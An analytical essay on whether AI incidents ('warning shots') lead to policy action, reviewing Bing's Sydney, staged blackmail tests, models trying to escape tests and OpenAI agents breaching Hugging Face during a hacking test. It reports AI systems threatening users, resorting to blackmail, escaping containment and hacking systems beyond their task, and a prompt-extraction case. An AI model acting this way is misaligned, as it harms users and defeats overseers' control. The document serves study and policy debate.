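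More careful supporters reply that they never claimed a shock would be enough to force action. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* introduces the "Risk Awareness Moment", a point after which concern about AI is so high that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". On this account, an incident creates an opportunity that groups with a proposal and political allies can use.

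This is a much better claim, but it no longer implies that an incident forces action. It is also harder to refute, because supporters can blame any inaction on poor preparation. It can still be tested against the record from before each incident. If a bill with powerful sponsors was already in the legislature, the preparation had been done, and a failure to act counts against the view.

### What the view predicts for 2023 to 2026

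If the view is right, the strongest reactions should follow the incidents that were most visible and did the most harm. An embarrassing chatbot should lead to little more than changes by its maker, while deaths or a break-in at another company should lead to investigations and binding rules. When the most harmful incidents are not the most visible, visibility should matter more at first, because people cannot respond to an incident they have not heard of.

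The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits this pattern. It was highly visible, reaching 100 million users in two months, but it was not a disaster. Governments set up AI safety institutes, and the countries at Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit signed a non-binding declaration.

On this view, staged tests should have the least effect, because they have no victims and often get little coverage. *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* reports that Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper traced what happened after 1,002 published test findings. Of the 185 that concerned a named AI company, one led to binding government action. In that case, Amazon had reported a narrow way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, and the US government pulled the model for three weeks. The low rate fits the view, but the exception counts against it, because the government acted on a technical weakness rather than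 a public disaster.

If the view is right, new laws should also resemble proposals that existed before the incident, and several similar incidents should lead to more action than a single one. Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years. By that standard, the period for a response to Bing's messages ended in February 2025, and the period for the Hugging Face breach ends in July 2028. If legislators have done little about the breach by December 2026, that is only weak evidence against the view. A widely reported death in 2023 or 2024 that led to no binding action within two years, even though a suitable bill was already pending, would be much stronger evidence against it.

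## The view that incidents will be explained away or answered in the wrong place

Sceptics doubt that a serious incident would force action for two different reasons, which people often confuse. Some expect no reaction, because people will explain the incident away. Others expect a strong reaction aimed at something other than the development of more capable AI, such as the hackers who misused a model or the company that left its servers unpatched. Evidence for one view can count against the other. If a government buys AI defences after a cyberattack, for example, that fits the second view but not the first.

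### Why an alarming event may change nobody's mind

About a year and a half after Bing's chatbot threatened its users, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Anyone could observe the threats, but whether they were a warning about later systems or a minor bug depended on what the observer already believed about AI. By definition, a warning shot does no terrible harm, so a sceptic can always point to the lack of harm. Gwern therefore thinks it is circular to promise to worry about AI after a warning shot, because that only means one will be convinced by whatever one finds convincing.

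The same disagreement exists about the Cold War. Some people take its many nuclear near misses as proof of how dangerous the period was, and others point out that no nuclear war followed. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that staff had seen earlier faults cause no harm and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance. Gwern thinks it is especially likely with AI because a weak system's attempts at manipulation look incompetent or even funny, much as a small child's death threat does.

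The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face drew this kind of reading. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, listed one reason to worry more after the breach and two to worry less. The breach was earlier and more dramatic than the writer had expected, but the Chinese cyberdefence involved had apparently worked well, and as far as anyone could tell nobody was harmed. The post called the net effect indeterminate. Weighing the evidence this way is reasonable, although a defence that held against one group of agents may not hold against better ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column on the same breach, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied.

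Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people need a way to interpret an AI incident before it happens, or they will not understand what they are seeing. She imagines a misaligned AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time, and the early explanations include a power cut and a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following are arguing about end-of-life care.

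In the January 2026 variation on *AI 2027*, similar hospital deaths quickly lead to a new law. The developer's records reveal the cause, and Congress has already debated a bill. Both accounts are fiction and can't settle the matter, but together they suggest that finding the cause quickly and credibly matters a great deal. Three Mile Island gives Elmore some real support, because a film about a nuclear cover-up had already given the public a way to interpret the accident.

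Agreeing on what an incident means may be harder now than it was in 1979. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points to political groups that get their news from separate feeds and no longer agree on basic facts. One way to avoid both this problem and Gwern's circle is to agree on an event's meaning before it happens. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests describing a planned demonstration to politicians or military leaders and asking them to agree that, if it succeeds, something must be done. An official who agreed could still back out, but would have to explain why.

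### The collective shrug and the Lemoine effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if companies built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with anything like today's methods, it would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, in the book's online supplement, reports that around 2010 people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the supplement describes humanity's response as "a collective shrug".

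Part of their explanation is that each event happened in the least worrying way possible. The models tried to escape in only a small fraction of runs, in contrived settings, and may have been playing a role. The explanation also holds that damage will not grow in proportion to ability as systems approach superintelligence.

In *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. They say the subject then becomes hard to raise again, even after the technology has improved enough to justify concern. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It could begin with a single premature alarm, whereas normalisation, as defined earlier, takes a series of incidents.

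They also doubt that developers learn much from their failures. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. An AI company whose model misbehaves can retrain it until the behaviour is rare, but nobody can yet explain in similar detail what went wrong inside the model. This is a serious objection to the hope that small accidents will teach engineers to prevent large ones. It applies less to the software around a model, where OpenAI found and closed the gap behind its September 2026 containment failure.

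The shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares described in August 2025 fit much of the response to incidents at the time, but it does not fit the reaction to the Hugging Face breach a year later. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reported that, within about a week of the company's disclosure, a member of the House had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. By September, senators had sent OpenAI separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI laboratories in a panic, with a worst case in which both parties rushed to slow or stop AI before the election.

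None of these reactions was binding, and a defender of the view could say that Washington produces letters and bills even when it isn't taking a problem seriously. But the Lemoine effect predicts that alarm will fade, and far more officials responded to the Hugging Face breach than to Bing's insults. The breach was also much more serious, so the comparison is imperfect. Soares himself wrote in the New York Times that anyone not already worried about AI should be after the past few weeks, according to *Against Moloch 38*, an issue of an AI newsletter. He evidently thought an incident could still change some minds.

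### How a disaster can become a reason to build more AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think a disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so it may not turn anyone against building a stronger one. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could also say that a more intelligent model would have detected the trick.

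Such arguments are self-serving, but they can also be partly true. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company "detected and dissected" the intrusion largely with its own AI. An attack like that gives the victim, and every other company with something to protect, a good reason to want better AI.

Competition can push the same way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human mental work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the winner gains a prize *V*; otherwise both rivals suffer a loss *D*. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

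- Going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival go first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is the better choice once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deployment is worth the risk for the deploying rival only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because both sides race there even though the winner expects a net loss from winning.

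If *I* = 1, *π* = ½ and *D* = 10, the rivals race once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment is worth its risks only above 12. Suppose a warning shot then persuades both that *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 20. They still race above 2, but deployment is now worth its risks only above 22. If each rival also believes its own system is safer than the other's, a larger *D* gives it another reason to finish first, so the warning shot speeds up the race.

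Tan's result depends on the assumption that rivals respond to an incident by revising *D*, the size of the disaster. After a real incident, they might instead conclude that their systems are less safe than they had thought, which would lower *π*. In the same formula, cutting *π* from ½ to ¼ raises the threshold for racing from 2 to 4, so they would wait longer. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and winner-takes-all. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals choose before the race begins. In that model, a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable.

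Tan proposes sharing the prize and imposing liability. A developer would put up a large sum before deployment and lose the money if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. He thinks a warning shot can slow the race if it is severe enough to make governments adopt such measures.

Both halves of this argument came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, reported in Liu's (2026) *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Joni Ernst, a Republican, answered talk of a pause by saying that China would not pause, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents run loose when it controls its internet so tightly. The subcommittee's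 chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. This is looser than Tan's scheme because developers would pay only after the harm.

### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

Yudkowsky and Soares' main historical example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more infectious to study them. Biosecurity experts had warned before 2020 that a laboratory leak could start a pandemic. Then COVID-19 killed millions, and scientists could not rule out a leak as its origin. They argue that even a small chance that such research was to blame should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments. Few scientists do that work, and its benefits have been slight. Governments fought the pandemic at enormous cost, yet in August 2025 the research was still going on around the world, largely unrestricted.

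The example is now partly out of date. In May 2025 an American executive order called for a new policy on this research, and Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed its deadline. The government released the policy on 28 July 2026. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that work already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its own rules.

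The pandemic therefore looks like a warning that drew a response, but a very slow one. The policy came more than six years after the outbreak, well outside the two years in which Birkland looks for an event's effects, and it restricts what the US government funds, not what other countries or private laboratories do. ASPR describes it as a response to the executive order, so it is also unclear how much COVID-19 contributed to it. A six-year delay offers little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to become uncontrollable within a few years.

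Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some specialists think the new policy is a mistake because they fear it will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Developers of AI for cyberdefence similarly argue that defenders need dangerous capabilities too.

A misdirected response to an AI incident could also help efforts to restrain AI. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

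### Eight criteria for a successful warning shot

In 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to more capable general AI listed eight conditions an event must meet to produce what they would consider an effective response. They applied these conditions to several imagined disasters, including a cyberattack that uses AI to disrupt an essential service.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
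|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible given what people know now | Probably; similar attacks have happened without AI |
| Timely | It comes while prevention of the larger danger is still possible | Probably; the necessary AI abilities already exist |
| Visceral | It makes an impression on people | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | The effects arrive quickly enough to create a shared moment | Doubtful, because attacks may worsen gradually |
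| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what observers thought plausible | Doubtful, unless the harm or the AI's role is extreme |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Probably |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely; demand for AI defences is the likelier result |
| Response available | A well-formed policy exists, with well-placed advocates | Left out, since it depends on preparation and not on the event |

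Past attacks show that technical severity and public impression can differ. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The attack never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol.

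A cyberattack is less likely to surprise people, because films and experts have been predicting such attacks for decades. One disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, although nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. The worry about gradual change extends beyond hacking and beyond people who want a halt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that people will lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly", without clear warning signs.

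Attribution should be the easier problem, because AI agents can leave traces, such as code that changes faster than a person could type, and model providers sometimes catch the misuse themselves. Backlash is the harder one. After a real espionage campaign, for example, Anthropic justified continued development by pointing to its model's value for defence. And if a hostile state was behind the attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that state. The researchers acknowledge that people might lose faith in AI defences if the disruption lasted long enough.

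Their other cases involve different obstacles. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI had helped. If police used armed robots against a crowd, people might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer and ignore the AI developers. The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so governments should not wait for one.

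The criteria are a useful checklist, but it isn't clear that an event needs to meet all of them. Two of them are in tension, because the more likely an event looks beforehand, the fewer people it will surprise. The researchers also do not say how to weigh an event that strongly meets six criteria but fails one.

They also judge resilience differently for pandemics and for AI. They criticise governments for doing so little after COVID-19 to stockpile protective equipment or monitor wastewater, but they count a warning about AI as wasted if it leads to spending on cyberdefence. This is consistent if the danger they care about is a superintelligence that no defence could stop. Someone who thinks cyberattacks are the main danger would call the same spending the right response.

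### What would count against the view

Because that disagreement is about the danger itself, a determined pessimist can call almost any reaction the wrong one. They can object that a law on hacking doesn't address loss of control, that a liability law doesn't stop the AI race, or that a pause at one company lets its rivals catch up. Critics make a broader version of this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares' book. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

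The prediction market question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* set a stricter test. A single event had to make more than two major AI developers turn sharply towards alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Small events that gradually changed attitudes did not count. Traders at one point put the chance at 18%. OpenAI's pauses in August and September would not have met this standard on their own, since they involved one company.

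The claim that people will explain incidents away would be weaker if near misses regularly led to binding action. The US government's temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model is one such case. The AI Futures Project's 4% poll forecast is another test, because a much higher figure would show that AI had not stayed a minor concern. Testing the Lemoine effect requires comparing incidents of similar severity. If a second breach like the one at Hugging Face drew a faster or stricter response than the first, the public would have become more sensitive to the alarm, not less.

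The claim that governments will respond in the wrong place would be wrong if, after an incident, a legislature passed a law restricting how companies train, test or internally use their most capable models. Money for AI defences or longer sentences for hackers would support the claim. Liability would count against it only if developers had to bear enough of the risk to change what they build. The House "kill switch" bill targets the models themselves, so its passage would be clear evidence against the claim.

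## The view that the response has matched the harm

Some people think the weak reactions were mostly right. They disagree with both the people who expect incidents to force action and the people who expect excuses, since both groups treat a weak reaction as a failure. They point out that most early incidents hurt nobody, that companies fixed them within days, and that many happened only because a user or tester had steered a model into playing a role. A legislature that passed a law after each one would have wasted its time and probably written bad laws.

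John Gruber held roughly this view of Bing's chatbot in February 2023. In Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech*, he noted that Microsoft had clearly labelled the product a beta, and that neither its strange conversations nor its wrong answers seemed to have caused any harm. IT Brew's *Bing's off-the-rails 'Sydney' chatbot shows limits of language models* treated the episode as a lesson in the business risk of rushing such models into products.

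### The role-play explanation

A language model continues a text in the way its training makes likely. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares this to improvised comedy, where actors accept whatever premise a partner offers and build on it. Microsoft's chatbot had hidden instructions that gave it a name, a manner and a list of rules. When a journalist brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people repress, the chatbot said it did not know whether it had one. It wrote about wanting to be free only after he asked it to imagine having one and to be as unfiltered as possible. McGregor thinks the hidden instructions, the earlier messages and the way people write online can explain every reply in the conversation.

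On this account, even an instruction is only more text that influences the model's output. McGregor told ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits", then typed "Shave and a haircut", and ChatGPT completed the jingle with that phrase.

Microsoft gave a similar explanation. It said that long sessions confused the model. It also said that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the questions, but that most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. If that is right, limiting the length of conversations was a sensible fix.

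The explanation accounts well for where the words came from, but it does not show that they are harmless. A distressed user can act on a chatbot's words whether or not any intention lies behind them. Role-play also matters more once a model has tools, because an agent playing a hacker may hack a real system.

Role-play also does not explain the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face very well. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. In *Agentene går ikke amok* ("The agents are not running amok"), Berrefjord (2026), a researcher at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, gives a different reason not to see the breach as a rebellion. She argues that the models never tried to escape, and that they had been told to solve a test and went looking for the answers. But she does not find this reassuring, and suggests that people should perhaps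 worry more about machines that do as they are told.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the general case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not use "normal" to mean unimportant. They later conceded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

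Their main claim is that both the benefits and the dangers of AI come mostly from its use, which spreads slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They had looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer tools can fail badly outside the laboratory. One hospital system for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help detect a case before the doctor does.

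If AI takes decades to spread, ordinary institutions have time to learn from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators played only a small part, but the threat of losing a licence kept companies careful.

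They extend this reasoning to misalignment. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone gave such a machine an important job. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

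Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than restrictions on the model. Resilience also includes mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. They oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who may have powerful AI. In a slide deck also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

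Narayanan and Kapoor admit that ordinary institutions sometimes fail. Social media companies have arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators have been slow to respond. They think this is partly because the harm is hard to attribute. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users. A chatbot that harms someone over months of conversation may be closer to the social media case.

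### What the 2026 incidents changed

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) updated their view on 14 September 2026, after further reports of OpenAI's agents getting out of tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* describes a split between AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a crisis of alignment, and security professionals, who mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards the security professionals, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in AI control, the methods that restrict and monitor agents, because today's methods may not hold against more capable agents.

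They think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", roughly that AI's abilities and dangers grow without sudden jumps. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. By most accounts, the harm was small. Scientific American called the disclosed damage from the July breach limited, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models never left OpenAI's computers. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that tests like OpenAI's were "totally normal". But he expected people to look back on the breach as a turning point, because models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

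Kapoor and Narayanan write that in their original essay they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. These concessions are serious because the 2025 argument relied on the slow spread of AI products to give institutions time, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, before that slow spread could offer any protection.

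### Who gains from alarm

In a more political version of this view, companies publicise frightening results to gain attention or favourable rules. The suspicion of a publicity motive appeared early. On 23 July 2026 the software blogger Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in the headline whether the Hugging Face breach was the first runaway agent "or a very bad marketing stunt".

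Some critics object mainly to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that the word excuses OpenAI, which does not appear to have barred its agents from hacking outside servers. Higgins's argument implies that a company gains from alarm because people blame the machine instead of its maker. This is a reason to hold the company more responsible, and it gives little support to calls for a milder response.

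The charge about favourable rules comes mostly from President Trump's allies. David Sacks, one of his advisers on AI, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that September's wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. This implies that companies selling access to closed models want the government to restrict free ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully that restricting powerful models would leave the market to fewer firms, and they do not accuse anyone of inventing the danger.

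The charge that AI companies exaggerate danger is a weak explanation of the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face published its own account of the intrusion, and the incident brought OpenAI pressure from Congress and two interruptions to its own training. A company may still exaggerate a real event, but a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that it did. Companies that sell chips or AI services also have a motive to play down the danger.

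Trump has gone further than his allies. On 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about AI that would not come true, according to CP24's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that he predicted the technology would do "more good than bad". The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of its money from AI chips, agreed that there was too much alarm.

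Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with the charge that they want rules for their own profit. Both could be true if light rules would help large companies and strict ones would ruin them, but then whether the charge holds depends on which rules the companies are asking for.

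His position is also quite different from Narayanan and Kapoor's, since they want clearer liability and he rejects new controls. Despite the relaxed tone of his posts, he issued an order on AI oversight in June and cited his administration's actions against Anthropic as proof that it could stop a company from doing harm. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same summer: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

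### If the harm comes all at once

Responding in proportion to past harm works when harm grows in steps, because each accident shows what response the next may require, but it fails if the first very large harm is sudden and irreversible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a fear of such a harm in September 2026, writing that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. This forecast may be wrong, but the small damage done so far does not refute it.

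Kapoor and Narayanan answer with the continuity hypothesis, and the summer's incidents give it some support. But all the evidence comes from agents that somebody caught, so an agent that hid its actions well would be missing from the record. Even the known cases took time to surface, such as the summer's incidents on government websites, which KQED reported in late September. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies are probably right anyway, because with a technology this unusual, it is dangerous for the West to slow down its defences.

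The other reply is that restrictions also have drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Berkman Klein Center's page of the same name (2026) announced in May. They call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

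People who hold this view cite encryption as a warning. The US government once feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so it restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Proponents argue that competitors can match the best AI models within months, so a restriction gains little time unless governments keep tightening it. Governments might end up approving every new model and banning those that anyone can download. Defenders could lose useful tools while determined attackers trained their own.

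This is a strong argument against bans and licences. It has less force against precautions that take little effort, such as incident reports, which Narayanan and Kapoor support anyway. Encryption is also an imperfect comparison, because police could still investigate crimes after they happened, and nobody expected a single misuse to cause irreversible harm.

Uncertainty does not settle the dispute either. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. They therefore object to restricting people based on such estimates. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay also has risks.

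The biggest problem for this view is that governments have also neglected resilience. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could not point to any concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although people on both sides of the argument want all three. They blame the federal government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking. The response may have matched the harm done so far, but governments have not made the preparations that would make it safe to wait.

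### What the view predicts for 2023 to 2026

If the view is right, incidents with victims should lead to lawsuits, investigations and laws about the product that caused the harm, and action should come faster where the cause is clear. The argument for treating AI as normal does not rule this out. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, that argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Incidents without victims should lead to little more than a repair by the company, and the alarm should fade once that is done.

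People who think the response has matched the harm expect alarm to fade, and so do people who worry about normalisation, so fading alone does not show who is right. Whether the repair works matters more. People were right to calm down if a company fixes a fault and nothing similar happens again, but they calmed down too soon if its next models fail in much the same way.

A binding restriction after a harmless event would count against the view, and the three-week withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model looks like one. Some of the reaction to the Hugging Face breach also counts against it. Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies, but they call the reaction "fierce" even though the harm was relatively small, which makes it disproportionate. The view would also be weaker if a chatbot clearly contributed to a death and neither the courts nor legislators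 responded.

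## Alarming behaviour without a victim: Bing's Sydney and the blackmail tests

In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often resorted to blackmail in a staged test. Both incidents became famous, though neither had a victim. None of the rival views implies much official action after an event like this, so a mild reaction doesn't show which is right. It is more useful to look at what the companies changed, whether the changes lasted, and how politicians used the stories.

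### Ten days with Sydney

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The first problems were factual errors, including invented figures for the clothing company Gap in the launch demonstration, as Willison (2023) reported in *Bing*. On 12 February a tester asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and the film was not out yet. When the tester disagreed, it wrote, "You have not been a good user", and offered the tester a button for admitting the mistake.

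Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posed as an OpenAI developer and got Bing's chatbot to print its hidden instructions, which gave its internal codename as Sydney. When he later asked for its honest opinion of him, it called him a potential threat, wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It also said it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. According to the instructions he had extracted, Sydney could act only inside the chat box, so it could not have reported him.

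Bing's chatbot insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to an NPR story carried by GBH. O'Brien found the exchange unsettling even though he knew the chatbot could not think or feel.

The best-known conversation appeared in the New York Times on 16 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) withdrew his praise from a week earlier, when he had called Bing his favourite search engine. Sydney had told him that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to talking about love.

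The next day, Microsoft limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more, so few people would have noticed the daily limit. The chatbot also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. When asked about its feelings, it now said it preferred not to continue the conversation.

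Microsoft said it set the limits in response to its testers' feedback and did not mention any regulator. Officials may still have taken an interest, but Microsoft set the limits voluntarily and could lift them at any time.

Within about a week, Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and was already planning further increases, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The daily limit reached 100 on 24 February, and on 8 March Microsoft allowed ten turns per session and 120 per day, as Digital Trends reported. By the end of the month the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Both had quadrupled in six weeks. Microsoft later dropped the waiting list and let anyone with a Microsoft account use the chatbot.

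Microsoft said engineering progress had given it the confidence to allow longer chats, which may well be true. But it also faced pressure from users, much of it for a less restricted product. Windows Central described a social media backlash against the limits, and some of the people Popular Science quoted missed the chatbot's eccentricity. These users were annoyed about getting less AI, the opposite of a backlash against the technology.

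Microsoft had been much stricter with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within days, after it began posting racist and sexist messages. Sydney stayed online throughout. The milder response does not necessarily mean Microsoft had become careless, because Tay's messages were public and attacked real groups of people, while Sydney's went to individual testers who had agreed to try an unfinished product. Bing was also a much more valuable product to keep running, as Microsoft was competing with Google.

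### The complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, months before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him, "You are irrelevant and doomed". It had also said that reporting it would be useless because nobody would listen to him. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but they closely resemble what testers saw in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models, but did not comment on Gupta's exchange.

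The post shows that a complaint reached a Microsoft website, but not that anyone working on Bing read it. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the post, noted that the Microsoft representative who answered had no idea what was going on. If nobody passed the complaint on, this was an ordinary customer service failure. That may make it more worrying, since companies collect many more complaints than they investigate.

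The complaint weakens one of Microsoft's defences. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, made a similar point to NPR. He said the company did not regret the release and that there had been only a handful of strange conversations among about a million testers. Both men may be right about laboratories, but Microsoft had already tested a version of the chatbot on real users in India, and one of them had apparently found the problem.

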